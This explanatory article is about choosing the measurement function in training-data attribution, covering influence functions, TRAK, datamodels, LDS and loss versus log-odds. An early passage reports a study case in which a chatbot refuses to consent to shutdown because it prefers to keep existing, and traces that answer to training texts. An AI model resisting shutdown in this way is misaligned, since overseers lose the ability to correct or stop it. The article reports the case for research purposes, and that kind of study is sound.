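# Choosing the measurement function for training-data attribution

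## What attribution computes and where the measurement enters

Training-data attribution scores a machine-learning model's training examples by how much each one changes some aspect of the trained model's behaviour. Researchers use it to find mislabelled data, to choose data for further training, and to work out whether a worrying output comes from copied text or from something more general. To compute these scores, they must first choose a number to represent the behaviour. The measurement function, f, maps a trained model to that number.

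Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, worked on a question of this kind. A user tells a chatbot that an experiment is over and asks it to consent to being shut down. The chatbot's answer declines, on the ground that it would prefer to go on existing and learning. Which training texts made that answer likely? For a model with 52 billion parameters, the top-scoring text was a science-fiction scene in which a ship's computer named Hal pleads with the crew to stay. For a model with 810 million parameters, the top 20 texts merely had short strings in common with the answer, such as "continue" and "existing"; one of them was about coalition politics in Israel. (The answer came from a fine-tuned assistant and the scores from pretrained models, so the match is not perfect.)

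Those lists concern the probability of one exact paragraph. Someone who wants to know why the chatbot refused at all, whatever the wording, is asking about a different quantity and may get a different list.

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives every possible next token a raw score called a logit. A standard formula turns the logits into probabilities. The log-probability of a completion is the sum of the logarithms of its tokens' probabilities. It is zero if the model gives the text a probability of 1, and more negative the less likely the text is. The loss on a text is usually minus its log-probability, and training adjusts the model's parameters to lower the average loss. The gradient of a quantity lists its slope with respect to each parameter.

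The retraining counterfactual is the value f would have had if the model had trained without a given example. *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) starts from this counterfactual and from the reason hardly anyone computes it directly, which is that every example requires a new training run.

*MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) gives a clear definition of the measurement function. It represents a dataset as a vector w with one weight per example, where 0 leaves the example out and 1 counts it as usual. A learning algorithm A turns w into parameters θ, and the measurement function f maps θ to a single real number, such as the loss on one test example. Attribution is about how the output of the whole chain, f(A(w)), responds to changes in w. Notation and terms vary between papers. *MAGIC* uses φ for the measurement function and f for the whole chain,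 *TRAK* (Park, Georgiev and colleagues, 2023) calls the measurement function a "model output function", and *Concept Influence* (2026) calls it the "behavior of interest".

### From a reweighted example to a score

Influence functions replace the removal of an example with a tiny change in its weight, which calculus can handle. Koh and Liang's derivation goes like this:

1. Training has found the parameters θ̂ that minimise the average loss R(θ) over n examples. At a minimum the slope is zero, so ∇R(θ̂) = 0.
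2. Give one example z a little extra weight ε. Training now minimises R(θ) + εL(z, θ), where L(z, θ) is the loss on z, and the minimum moves to θ̂ + Δ. The slope is zero there too, so ∇R(θ̂ + Δ) + ε∇L(z, θ̂ + Δ) = 0.
3. For small ε the shift Δ is small. Replace both terms with their straight-line approximations around θ̂ and drop products of small quantities. What remains is HΔ + ε∇L(z, θ̂) ≈ 0, where H is the Hessian of R, the matrix of its second derivatives. Hence Δ ≈ −εH⁻¹∇L(z, θ̂).
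4. By the chain rule, f changes by about ∇f(θ̂)ᵀΔ. Substitute Δ and divide by ε.

The result is the influence score of z on f:

I(z; f) = −∇f(θ̂)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ̂)

The minus sign appears because extra weight on z moves the parameters in a direction that lowers the loss on z. The inverse Hessian accounts for the rest of the data, which Koh and Liang describe as a kind of resistance. The same extra weight moves the parameters further in directions that the other examples barely constrain. Removing z amounts to setting ε = −1/n, so the predicted change in f is −I(z; f)/n.

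This assumes a single, strictly convex minimum, which large neural networks do not have. Grosse and colleagues therefore replace H with a related matrix that is always invertible. They interpret the score more locally, as describing how the parameters would move if one lowered the loss on z while penalising drift from the model's current outputs and weights. This may differ from the effect of real retraining.

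H and ∇L(z, θ̂) depend on the training data and the trained parameters, so the choice of measurement f affects only ∇f(θ̂). This is called the query gradient, after the query, which is the prompt and completion on which f is measured.

Grosse and colleagues compute H⁻¹∇f once per query and then take its dot product with each training gradient. The training gradients are the same for every query, so the researchers compress the H⁻¹∇f vectors and process many queries in one pass over the data. Trying a second measurement on the same prompt therefore adds little compute to the search. MAGIC instead differentiates back through the entire training run, which takes three to five times as much compute as training, and has to do so again for each new measurement.

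The scores therefore depend on f only through its gradient at θ̂. Adding a constant to f changes no score, and multiplying f by a positive constant scales all of a query's scores equally, so their order stays the same. Because f must have a gradient, *Concept Influence* requires it to be differentiable. The number of correct answers on a test usually doesn't change when the parameters change slightly, so its gradient, and therefore every score, is zero almost everywhere.

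### Signs

From here on, a positive score means that extra weight on the example raises the measurement, f. The literature has no single sign convention, which affects how a ranked list should be read. When f is the log-probability of the answer, examples that support the answer score positive. Replacing it with the loss, which is the negative log-probability, reverses every sign and puts those examples at the bottom of the ranking.

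Koh and Liang use the loss, so helpful examples get negative scores. In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) also start from the loss, but they drop the minus sign and call the result a reduction in query loss, so helpful examples rank highest.

| | Measurement | Minus sign in the formula | A positive score means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Koh and Liang | loss on a test example | yes | loss rises |
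| Grosse and colleagues | log-probability of a completion | yes | completion becomes likelier |
| Yu and colleagues | loss on an answer token | no | loss falls |
| Park and colleagues | any f | no | f falls, as the formula stands |

### Two measurements, two rankings

Take a toy model with two parameters and a Hessian equal to the identity matrix, so that H⁻¹ drops out. It has two training examples, A with loss gradient (1, 0) and B with loss gradient (0, 1). Suppose one analyst measures the log-probability of the chatbot's exact refusal, and its query gradient is (−1, −0.2). Another measures the margin by which refusing outscores consenting, and its query gradient is (−0.2, −1). The numbers are invented. Each score is minus a dot product:

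| | Exact refusal | Refusal over consent |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.2 |
| B | 0.2 | 1 |

A ranks first when the analyst measures the exact refusal and B ranks first when the analyst measures the margin, even though the model, data and attribution method are the same. All four scores are positive, so the analysts agree that both examples push towards refusal and disagree only about which one matters more. An analyst who used the loss on the exact refusal would get −1 for A and −0.2 for B. Sorting from highest to lowest would then put B first only because using the loss reverses the sign.

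The gradient of a sum is the sum of the gradients, so influence is linear in f:

I(z; af₁ + bf₂) = a·I(z; f₁) + b·I(z; f₂)

Adding the two measurements gives a query gradient of (−1.2, −1.2), with A and B both at 1.2. The effects on the two measurements also add under real retraining, because the change in a sum is the sum of the changes. This differs from additivity across training examples, which assumes that removing a group has the same effect as all the single removals added up and is only an approximation.

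Attributing an average takes little compute because attribution scores are linear in the query gradient, so the score for an average gradient equals the average of the individual scores. *Bergson* (Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues, 2026) describes an open-source attribution library that can average or sum the gradients of many queries and then score the training data once against the result.

Rescaling each query to unit length breaks this. TrackStar, the method in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues, 2024), divides the query gradient and the training gradient by their lengths, after a curvature correction, so that the score is a cosine. Rescaling the training gradients prevents examples with very large gradients from ranking near the top for query after query. The ranking for any single query stays the same when its gradient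 is rescaled, but the rescaling changes how much each query counts in a total.

Suppose the margin's query gradient were three times as long, (−0.6, −3). The raw scores on the two measurements would then add up to 1.6 for A and 3.2 for B. If we scale each measurement's scores to unit length before adding, A and B tie at about 1.18. It may be reasonable to keep a query with a long gradient from dominating, but the result is no longer the influence on the summed measurement. This comes up in ordinary use, since a sample configuration that Quirke and colleagues print for a set of biosecurity questions turns on both unit-length scaling and averaging.

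### Methods, a test and a baseline

Many of the methods that scale to large models compare the gradient of a query objective with the gradients of training examples, as Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) point out in *dattri-LLM*. The methods differ mostly in what they do to the gradients before comparing them.

- Influence functions use the formula above, with some approximation to H⁻¹, because the full matrix has a row and a column for every parameter. EK-FAC (eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature) treats each layer separately, builds its curvature from two much smaller matrices, and then refits the eigenvalues. TRAK and TrackStar shrink the gradients by random projection and estimate curvature from the gradients themselves.
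- Gradient similarity leaves the curvature out and takes a plain dot product or cosine. TracIn, a relative, adds up dot products over checkpoints saved during training.
- Unrolling differentiates back through the training run, exactly in MAGIC and approximately in a method called SOURCE.
- Datamodels are regressions on retrained models. Ilyas, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Datamodels*, trained 300,000 image classifiers on random halves of CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images. They recorded the measurement in each classifier and regressed it on which examples had been in the training half. The coefficients are the scores. Here f is the target of the regression and needs no gradient.

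The usual test of such scores is the linear datamodeling score (LDS), which Park and colleagues introduced. Researchers draw equal-sized random subsets of the training data, retrain a model on each, and take the measurement in every retrained model. They also add up the attribution scores of the examples in each subset. The LDS is the Spearman rank correlation between these sums and the measured values, averaged over queries. A value of 1 means that the sums rank the retrained models in the same order as the measured values do.

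Quirke and colleagues ran the test on GPT-2, a small language model, with 50 queries and 400 retrained models. MAGIC scored 0.98, SOURCE 0.39, EK-FAC 0.26 and TrackStar 0.18. A value near 1 is possible because they follow Ilyas and Engstrom in fixing the random initialisation and the data order, so only the choice of data can change f.

Without that precaution, two runs on the same subset give different values of f, and this noise limits how high the LDS can be. *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution* (Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse, 2026) estimates that for a small classifier on CIFAR-10, the variance from retraining noise is typically 3.43 times the variance from the choice of subset. By the paper's formula for ordinary correlation, even perfect attribution would reach only about 0.77 with five runs averaged per subset. For GPT-2 on Wikipedia text, the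 ratio is 0.39. The ratio depends on the measurement as well as the training process, so LDS values for different measurements are not directly comparable.

As *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* (2026) points out, the LDS test sums individual scores, which can lose the joint effects of examples, and its rank correlation does not check whether the predicted changes are the right size. The test also takes f as given, so a high LDS is evidence that the scores predict f but does not show that f was the right thing to measure.

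BM25, the common baseline, comes from text search and uses nothing from the model. It ranks documents by the words they share with the query and gives rare words more weight. In the variant that Grosse and colleagues use to pre-filter training data, each token shared by the query and the document adds log((C − c + 0.5)/(c + 0.5) + 1) to the score, where C is the number of documents and c is the number that contain the token. The score doesn't depend on the measurement f, so for a given query text BM25 returns the same ranking whichever f is chosen.

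Chang and colleagues found that BM25 was better than their own gradient method, TrackStar, at retrieving passages that state a fact. TrackStar was better at retrieving passages that raised the probability of the correct answer when the model took one more training step on them.

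## Explaining the model's prediction or its error

An image classifier labels a photograph of an antelope "deer". To explain why it predicted "deer", someone debugging the classifier measures the log-probability of the predicted label ŷ, log p(ŷ). To explain why it missed "antelope", they measure the loss on the true label y, L(y) = −log p(y). A positive score on log p(ŷ) means that giving the training example more weight makes "deer" more likely. A positive score on L(y) means that the extra weight makes "antelope" less likely, but the lost probability may go to a third animal.

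Papers have often conflated explaining a model's prediction with explaining its error since influence functions were first used in deep learning. Koh and Liang open by asking why a system made a particular prediction, but their main formula gives a training example's effect on the loss at a labelled test point. Several later papers also measure effects on the loss while describing their aim as explaining predictions. *AIDE* (2024), a method that explains classifications by showing training examples, defines influence as the change in the test point's loss and counts an example as supporting the prediction when it lowers that loss. Bacha and George (2025), in *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, likewise describe a supporting example as one that pushes the prediction towards the correct label. For the misclassified antelope, such an example works against the model's prediction.

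*Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions* (Han, Wallace and Tsvetkov, 2020) separates explaining a model's prediction from explaining its error. It aims to explain the prediction, so it uses the loss on the predicted label rather than the true one.

### When the choice only changes the sign

If the model is right, y and ŷ are the same label, so switching measurements only flips the signs.

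With two labels, the choice hardly matters for errors either. The two probabilities add up to 1, so whatever raises p(ŷ) lowers p(y) by the same amount. Differentiating the logarithms gives

∇log p(ŷ) = −(p(y)/p(ŷ)) ∇log p(y) = (p(y)/p(ŷ)) ∇L(y)

The log-probabilities of the two labels therefore produce exactly reversed rankings. Scores on log p(ŷ) equal scores on L(y) times a positive constant, which is 0.25 if the model gives the wrong label a probability of 0.8 and the right one 0.2. For two-label problems, Park and colleagues use the classifier's single raw logit as f. The logit depends only on the input, so the measurement doesn't use a label.

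In Koh and Liang's best-known debugging example, they trained a model on 20,000 diabetic patients to predict whether a patient would be readmitted to hospital. The data originally included 24 children under ten, of whom 3 had been readmitted. Koh and Liang deleted 20 of the 21 who had not, and the model then misclassified many children in the test set. For one of these, picked at random, the 4 remaining training children were 30 to 40 times as influential as the next most influential patients. The 3 readmitted children raised the loss on the true label and the fourth lowered it. Because there are only two outcomes, the same influence scores explain both why the model predicted readmission and why it was wrong.

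In the experiments of Han and colleagues, too, measuring the true label instead of the predicted one would only have flipped the signs of the scores on the model's errors. Both tasks had two labels. The first was to tell positive from negative sentiment, and the second was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, with the usual three labels merged into two. They also standardised the scores across the training set, which removes the constant. Their retraining check supports the scores as an explanation of the prediction. Removing the 10% of training examples with the most positive scores lowered the model's confidence in its original prediction by 6.0% on the sentiment task, compared with 1.7% for removing a random 10%. On the sentence task, the drop was 11.6%, and random removal made almost no difference.

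A study can easily score one quantity and check another. Pezeshkpour, Jain and colleagues (2021), in *An Empirical Comparison of Instance Attribution Methods for NLP*, define their gradient scores using the loss on the test label. To check the scores, they remove the top-ranked examples, retrain, and look for a drop in the probability of the class the model originally predicted. If "test label" means the true label, the scores and the check concern different classes whenever the model is wrong. Their models were 90.6% and 71.2% accurate on the two tasks, so this would affect roughly a tenth of the test points in one task and over a quarter in the other.

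### Three labels

With a third label, the two measurements can disagree about more than sign. Suppose a classifier gives the true label a probability of 0.2, the predicted label 0.7 and one other label 0.1. Each probability comes from the logits s through p_k = exp(s_k)/Σ_j exp(s_j), so

∂log p_k/∂s_j = 1 − p_j if j = k, and −p_j otherwise

Raising a label's own logit helps it by one minus its current probability. Raising a rival's logit hurts it by the rival's probability.

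Now take three invented training examples. Extra weight on A lowers the true label's logit by 1, extra weight on B raises the predicted label's logit by 1, and extra weight on C lowers the other label's logit by 1. To first order, the effects are:

| | Loss on the true label | Log-probability of the prediction | Predicted-minus-true margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | +0.8 | +0.2 | 1 |
| B | +0.7 | +0.3 | 1 |
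| C | −0.1 | +0.1 | 0 |

A is the main culprit if the question is why the model missed the truth, and B if the question is why it gave the answer it gave. C changes sign. It takes probability away from the third label, and the true and predicted labels share what is released in proportion to what they already have. C therefore helps the true answer and the wrong answer at once. (Moving a logit by a full unit is a large step for a first-order estimate. The exact changes in the loss are about 0.86, 0.79 and −0.07, and in the log-probability of the prediction 0.14, 0.21 and 0.07, so the order holds.)

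The margin column is the sum of the other two, because log p(ŷ) − log p(y) = log p(ŷ) + L(y). It compares only the two labels' probabilities, so it doesn't reflect C and can't separate A from B. The choice among probabilities, log-odds and margins is partly a matter of scale, but here the margin also addresses a third question, why the model preferred one label to the other.

How far the rankings diverge depends on how likely the remaining labels are compared with the true one. If the third label had a probability of 0.001 and the true label still had 0.2, the problem would be close to the two-label case. A model that gives a wrong label a probability of 0.999 may be far from the two-label case if the remaining 0.001 is spread over many labels and the true one gets very little of it. This will often happen when language models are wrong, because their vocabularies contain many thousands of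 tokens.

### What real errors trace back to

*Representer Point Selection for Explaining Deep Neural Networks* (2018) describes a method that splits a class's score into contributions from training images. Of 181 test images of antelopes, the model misclassified 15, 12 of them as deer. For all 12, the same four training images were among those that most lowered the antelope score. These four images show antelopes but are labeled as other animals, such as zebra or elephant. Training on them had taught the model to lower the antelope score when a small antelope appears with something larger.

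Those four images behave like example A, and nothing about them is specific to deer. Lowering the antelope logit raises log p(deer) only in proportion to the probability the model gave "antelope". A search on the log-probability of "deer" could easily rank them below ordinary pictures of deer.

*Efficient Estimation of Influence of a Training Instance* (2020) started from a classifier's prediction and searched for the training images that most influenced it. For two birds that the classifier had called airplanes, those images were airplanes, which fits the pattern of example B. *Cross-Modal Latent Influence* (2026) reports a similar case, in which a model answered a question about a picture wrongly and the top training examples centred on visual evidence for that wrong answer. Each case is a single illustration, chosen by people who wanted to show that their method works.

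Chang and colleagues come closer to a systematic comparison. Their main experiment traced the correct answers to factual queries back to training passages, regardless of what the model had answered. For 51.5% of the facts, the top 10 passages included one that states the fact. They then took the 1,592 queries that their 8-billion-parameter model got wrong and traced the wrong answers instead. Of these answers, 28.5% had a supporting passage, and many of those were correct alternatives to the answer key. For example, the model gave Ricky Gervais's occupation as "actor" where the key has "comedian", and he is both. A much larger share of the passages matched only part of the query or answer, which Chang and colleagues read as a sign that the model was guessing from partial information. When it gave English as the language of the word "Présent", one of the top passages was a web page that repeatedly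 states that an entry is available only in English and some other languages.

That page helps explain why the model answered "English", but it wouldn't help someone looking for the missing evidence for "French". The two percentages come from different sets of queries, so they don't show how much the two rankings overlap for the same error. Ranking the corpus once for each answer would test this directly, with little extra compute.

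### Numbers instead of labels

For a model that predicts a number, such as a house price, the choice is between the signed output g(x) and the absolute error |g(x) − t|, where t is the true value. The gradient of the absolute error is ∇g(x) when the prediction is too high and −∇g(x) when it is too low, so on a single query the choice again affects only the sign. If the prediction is exactly right, the squared error has zero gradient and the absolute error has a kink, where its gradient is undefined. An analyst who wants to know where that prediction came from has to measure the signed output.

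With averages, a training example can change the output without changing the error, or change the error without changing the output. Suppose the model overprices one house by 10 and underprices another by 10. A training example that raises both predictions by 1 adds 1 to the average output but doesn't change the average absolute error. An example that raises the price that is too high by 1 and lowers the price that is too low by 1 adds 1 to the average error but doesn't change the average output.

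A toy problem from Bacha and George shows that explaining a prediction may tell us little about its error. The true rule is y = x₁ + x₂. All the training points lie on the x₁ axis except one, at (0, c), so only that point carries information about x₂. The model is fitted by ridge regression, which penalises large coefficients with strength λ. At a test point (0, t), it predicts tc²/(c² + λ), all of which comes from the one informative point. With c = 2, λ = 1 and t = 5, the model predicts 4, but the true value is 5. The penalty causes this shortfall of 1, which would be smaller if the informative point had more weight.

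*Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (Wang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) uses the absolute error for its regression tests. This can make an LDS test harder to pass. If a model's output is 2 too high and removing some data lowers it by 3, the output changes by 3, but the absolute error falls from 2 to 0 and then rises to 1. Attribution scores are linear estimates, so they can't capture this reversal.

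### Generated text

A generated paragraph usually has no true label, so putting the model's own output into the test-loss formula explains the model's prediction, with the sign reversed. The chatbot's refusal to be shut down is an example, because there was no reference reply to compare it with. Chatbots also tend to sample their answers, so the text being studied may not be the model's most likely output.

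To explain a model's error, someone has to supply the text that the model should have written. *Contrastive Error Attribution for Finetuned Language Models* (2022) compares bad outputs with versions that people have corrected. Yu and colleagues fine-tuned a model on made-up facts, so each query has a known one-token answer, and they measure the loss on that token. They also show that the loss and the negative log-odds of a token have gradients in the same direction, so switching between them for a one-token query does not turn a question about the error into one about the prediction.

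### Which question suits which task

**Finding mislabelled data.** The usual method is self-influence, the effect of a training example on the loss for its own recorded label. Koh and Liang flipped 10% of the labels in a set of 4,147 emails, marked as spam or not, and used self-influence to decide which to inspect first. This found the flipped labels faster than starting with the emails that had the highest training loss. *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent* (2020), the paper behind TracIn, explains that a mislabelled example is an outlier, and little besides the example itself lowers the loss on its wrong label. The loss must be measured on the recorded label, even when the model predicts another. Suppose a two-label model gives a wrong recorded label a probability of 0.01. By the formula for two labels, measuring the loss on the predicted label instead would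 shrink the score about a hundredfold, so an example that a human should check could be missed.

One can also start from a test error and list the training examples that most raise the loss on the true label. *Detecting labeling bias using influence functions* (2026) tried this on training data with some labels deliberately flipped. For a misclassified handwritten digit, all 10 of the most harmful training images had flipped labels. For an image from CheXpert, a set of chest X-rays, only 3 of the 10 did. The method needs the test label to be correct. Otherwise, it lists training examples as harmful when they moved the model toward the right answer.

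For repairing an error, the loss on the true label is the better guide. Deleting C, for example, would make the wrong answer less likely, but it would also make the true answer less likely. If the aim is only to change which label ranks first, the margin is more suitable. Ilyas and colleagues measure the true label's logit minus the highest wrong one, which crosses zero where the model's answer changes between right and wrong. Their experiments made correct predictions wrong rather than repairing errors. For half of the CIFAR-10 test images, they could make the models wrong by removing fewer than 200 chosen training images, or by mislabelling 35 instead of removing any.

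**Explaining an answer to a user.** The measurement function here should score the output the model gave. The user often doesn't know the right answer, and C belongs in the explanation because it made the output more likely. Interviews with AI practitioners in *Towards User-Focused Research in Training Data Attribution for Human-Centered Explainable AI* (2024) suggest a similar split. End users could use attribution as context when deciding how far to trust a decision, while developers would use it to find the causes of errors. The study concludes that developers are the main audience, which may partly explain why test loss has remained a default.

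## Choosing between loss, probability, log-odds and margin

Once an analyst has decided which answer to measure, they can use the model's probability p for that answer, log p, the loss −log p, or the log-odds log(p/(1−p)) as the measurement. For a single query and a first-order method, this choice doesn't change which training examples rank highest, though many users expect it to.

The reason is the chain rule. If h is a strictly monotone function with a non-zero slope at the current p, then

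∇h(p) = h′(p) ∇p

Influence scores are linear in the query gradient, so replacing the probability p with a function h(p) multiplies every training example's score by the same number, h′(p). Probability, log-probability and log-odds therefore rank the training examples identically, and the loss reverses the ranking. This holds for influence functions, plain gradient dot products and the exact derivatives that Ilyas and Engstrom compute.

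### Sums over queries, tokens and checkpoints

In a sum over several queries, p differs from query to query, so h′(p) acts as a weight on each one. Log-odds are a convenient unit for comparing these weights. Writing ℓ for the log-odds,

dp/dℓ = p(1−p) and d(−log p)/dℓ = −(1−p)

The table shows how much each measurement moves per unit of log-odds, ignoring the sign of the loss:

| p | Probability | Loss | Log-odds |
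|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.0099 | 0.99 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.1 | 1 |
| 0.99 | 0.0099 | 0.01 | 1 |

For the same shift in log-odds, a summed loss counts a query at p = 0.5 fifty times as heavily as one at p = 0.99. It gives almost full weight to answers with p near 0, whereas a summed probability gives little weight to answers with p near 0 or 1.

Summed log-odds and summed loss can rank training examples differently. Suppose example A raises the log-odds by 0.1 on a query at p = 0.5, example B raises them by 1 on a query at p = 0.99, and neither affects the other query. B ranks first on summed log-odds, 1 to 0.1. To first order, though, A lowers the summed loss by 0.05 and B by only 0.01, so A ranks first on loss.

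The right ranking depends on the purpose. Someone trying to lower the average test loss should sum losses. Someone who wants the expected number of correct sampled one-token answers should sum probabilities, because the sum equals that number. With summed log-odds, queries the model answers confidently still count toward the total, but changes that few users would notice can also get a lot of credit. For example, B's large effect on the log-odds only raises p from 0.99 to about 0.996.

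The same weights affect comparisons between queries. If a training example raises the log-odds by 0.1 on both queries, it lowers the loss by 0.05 on the first and 0.001 on the second. An analyst who flags every change in loss above 0.01 would flag only the first. Dividing each query gradient by its length, as TrackStar does, cancels the size of h′(p). One-token queries then get the same scores on all these measurements, even after averaging, except that the sign is reversed for the loss.

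Tokens within a text behave like queries within a sum. A token that the model predicts with high probability contributes little to the gradient of a paragraph's loss, whereas a sum of token log-odds weights the tokens equally. This sum is not a function of the paragraph's total probability, so replacing the loss with it can change the ranking of training examples even for a single paragraph.

Methods such as TracIn, which evaluate the query at several checkpoints, have a similar problem, because p usually rises as the model learns the answer. If the measurement is the loss, a checkpoint where p = 0.5 gets fifty times the weight of one where p = 0.99, other things being equal. Averaging scores over independently trained models also combines scores computed at different values of p.

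### Large removals

A first-order score describes a small change, and the choice of scale affects how badly it fails for a large one. Suppose that ten training examples each add 1 to the log-odds of an answer, which would be −5 without them. With all ten, the log-odds are 5 and p is about 0.993. Here is what happens if someone adds up the ten scores to predict the effect of removing them all:

| Measurement | Predicted change | Actual change |
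|---|---|---|
| Log-odds | −10 | −10 |
| Probability | −0.07 | −0.99 |
| Loss | +0.07 | +5.0 |

The prediction for log-odds is exact only because the example assumes that contributions to the log-odds add up, which has to be tested in a real network. But probability and loss are both nearly flat where the model is confident, so their slopes there carry little information about what happens once the model becomes less confident.

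One can also predict the new parameters and evaluate f there, instead of multiplying the predicted parameter change by ∇f. *Rescaled Influence Functions* (2025) compares the two approaches for logistic regression and finds very little difference. In the toy example the difference would be huge, because the answer goes from nearly certain to nearly impossible, so the removals in the paper's experiments presumably changed the metric less.

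### Why datamodels use a margin

The chain-rule argument doesn't apply to datamodels, because they don't use ∇f. Linear models fitted to p and to log p will generally have different coefficients, which may rank the training examples differently.

Ilyas and colleagues first consider correctness, which is 1 if the retrained model classifies the image correctly and 0 if it doesn't. They reject it because it discards information about how confident the model was, and because least-squares regression is not designed for an outcome that takes only two values. In addition, the models they trained either all classified the image correctly or all misclassified it for more than 30% of the CIFAR-10 test images, so the regression had no variation to fit for those images.

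To choose among the remaining continuous candidates, they used a heuristic from least squares, whose textbook model assumes normally distributed noise around the fitted line. They trained 200 models on one random subset of the training data and evaluated each model on the full test set. For each test image, they tested whether the 200 outputs looked normally distributed. For correctness, the probability of the correct class and the cross-entropy loss, the test rejected normality for almost every image. They chose the correct-class margin (the correct logit minus the highest wrong one) because its p-values were spread evenly between 0 and 1, as they would be if the outputs were normal.

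Ilyas and colleagues say that this heuristic is neither necessary nor sufficient for the regression to work. It measures the noise between models trained on the same images, but a linear datamodel also needs the margin to change roughly linearly as images enter and leave the training set. Predicted and actual average margins had a correlation above 0.99 on new random subsets, which is good evidence that the margin does change this way, though it doesn't show that log-odds would have done worse.

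An additive scale makes it possible to estimate how many training images someone would have to remove to make the models misclassify a test image. Ilyas and colleagues add up the test image's largest coefficients until the total exceeds its average margin, and the number of coefficients added is the estimate. For 300 test images, these estimates correlated strongly with the numbers they found by retraining. A ranking alone couldn't provide the estimate, because the calculation compares the size of the scores with the size of the margin.

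"Wrong" here means that the average margin is below zero. Ilyas and colleagues note that this differs from being wrong more than half the time. For example, margins of 1, 1 and −4 have a negative average, but two of the three models are right.

### Why TRAK uses log-odds

Park and colleagues begin with logistic regression for two labels, where Pregibon gave a good approximation to the effect of leaving out one example in 1981. The model's raw score f is linear in its parameters, and the loss is log(1 + exp(−yf)), with y equal to 1 or −1 depending on the label. They wanted to put classifiers with many labels into the same form. Setting f to the log-odds of the correct label does this, because 1 + exp(−f) = 1 + (1−p)/p = 1/p, and so

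−log p = log(1 + exp(−f))

This is the two-label loss with y = 1. The alternative was to split a problem with c labels into c² two-label problems, which would mean a million problems for ImageNet, a large image dataset with 1,000 categories.

In a neural network, f isn't linear in the parameters, so TRAK replaces it with its straight-line approximation around the trained parameters. Training then looks like a logistic regression in which the input for each training example is the gradient of its log-odds. After random projection, this gradient becomes a shorter feature vector φᵢ. Before averaging over models and setting small scores to zero, the score of training example i for query z is

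φ(z)ᵀ (ΦᵀΦ)⁻¹ φᵢ (1 − pᵢ)

where Φ stacks the feature vectors of all the training examples and pᵢ is the probability of example i's correct label. The factor 1 − pᵢ converts the log-odds gradient back into the gradient of the training loss, apart from the sign.

The measurement function therefore enters TRAK twice, through the query and through the features of every training example. Replacing log-odds with another function of p rescales each φᵢ by a different amount. The last factor, which is ∂L/∂f in general, changes to keep its product with φᵢ the same, but ΦᵀΦ still changes. If f were the loss, a training example at p = 0.99 would have a weight of 0.0001 in that matrix instead of 1. This can change the ranking of training examples even for a single query.

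Park and colleagues advise linearising as much of the model's output as possible, but not too much. They say that using the loss as f goes too far and doesn't work well, because the loss is highly non-linear in the model's output. If we replace the loss with a linear approximation, the training objective becomes linear in the parameters and, unless it is flat, has no minimum. They also point out that no additive attribution method can predict f well unless f is close to a linear function of which examples are in the training set.

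The same logistic-regression derivation appears in *Small-to-Large Generalization* (2025), which likewise uses the logit as the measurement in that setting.

### Log-odds and the gap to the runner-up

Park and colleagues describe the datamodels margin as an approximation to log-odds. In terms of the logits s, with y as the correct label, the two quantities are

log-odds = s_y − log Σ_{j≠y} exp(s_j)

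gap to the runner-up = s_y − max_{j≠y} s_j

Log-odds compare the correct label with all its rivals together, while the gap compares it with only the strongest one. With K labels, the gap is at least as large as the log-odds and exceeds them by at most log(K−1). The two are equal when there are two labels, and differ by at most 2.2 for the ten labels of CIFAR-10. For a language model with a vocabulary of about 248,000 tokens, the difference can be as large as 12.4, so the gap may approximate the log-odds poorly when many tokens are plausible.

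The gap depends on both p and how the remaining probability is divided among the other labels. If the correct label has a probability of 0.5 and two rivals have 0.25 each, the gap is log 2, or about 0.69. If the rivals have 0.49 and 0.01, it is only about 0.02. The log-odds are zero in both cases. If the correct label has 0.4 and the rivals have 0.31 and 0.29, the model's top answer is correct and the gap is positive, but the log-odds are negative because p is below 0.5. The gap is therefore the better measurement for studying whether the model's top answer will change.

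For the same reason, switching between them can change the ranking for one query. Suppose the correct label has a probability of 0.5, the runner-up 0.4 and a third label 0.1. Extra weight on training example D lowers the runner-up's logit by 0.02, and extra weight on E lowers the third label's logit by 0.1. D ranks first on the gap between the correct label's logit and the runner-up's, because it raises that gap by 0.02 and E doesn't change it. But E ranks first on log-odds, which it raises by about 0.02, compared with 0.016 for D.

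Papers don't always use separate names for the margin and the log-odds. Wang and colleagues call their measurement for classification the "correct-class margin" in the main text, but the formula in their appendix is the negative log-odds. Comparing results across papers therefore requires checking the formula in each one.

### Near-certain answers

Multiplying a gradient by 0.00001 can change the ranking on a computer because the calculation has limited precision, although mathematically it has no effect. In bfloat16, a 16-bit number format common in training, any probability above about 0.998 rounds to 1. The computed loss is then 0, and so is its gradient if the software works from the rounded probability. Computing log-odds from the rounded probability is worse, because the formula divides by zero.

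Computing log-odds directly from the logits, using the formula above, avoids this problem. Leaving the correct label out of the sum is safer than computing the full sum and subtracting that label's term, because the subtraction loses precision when that label dominates. Yu and colleagues ran their model in bfloat16 but computed the losses in 32-bit precision.

They also derive bounds for the gradient with respect to the logits. For log-odds, the length of this gradient lies between 1 and √2, however confident the model is. For the loss, it is at most √2(1−p), so it approaches 0 as p approaches 1. The gradient with respect to the parameters also depends on how strongly the parameters affect the logits, so neither bound guarantees that it is large.

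### What recent studies measure

No single measurement function is standard. Wang and colleagues vary theirs by task, using the absolute error for regression, the negative log-odds for image classification, and the training loss for GPT-2 fine-tuned on Wikipedia text. *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (2025) uses the loss on each query when it evaluates scores with the LDS.

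Wang and colleagues explain that influence scores can be derived for any measurement function, but that some functions work better than others in practice. For influence functions on one query, switching between loss and log-odds can affect the LDS in only a few ways, because the LDS compares ranks and the switch either preserves or reverses the order of both the measured values and the summed scores. With one retrained model per subset, the LDS is therefore exactly the same on both scales.

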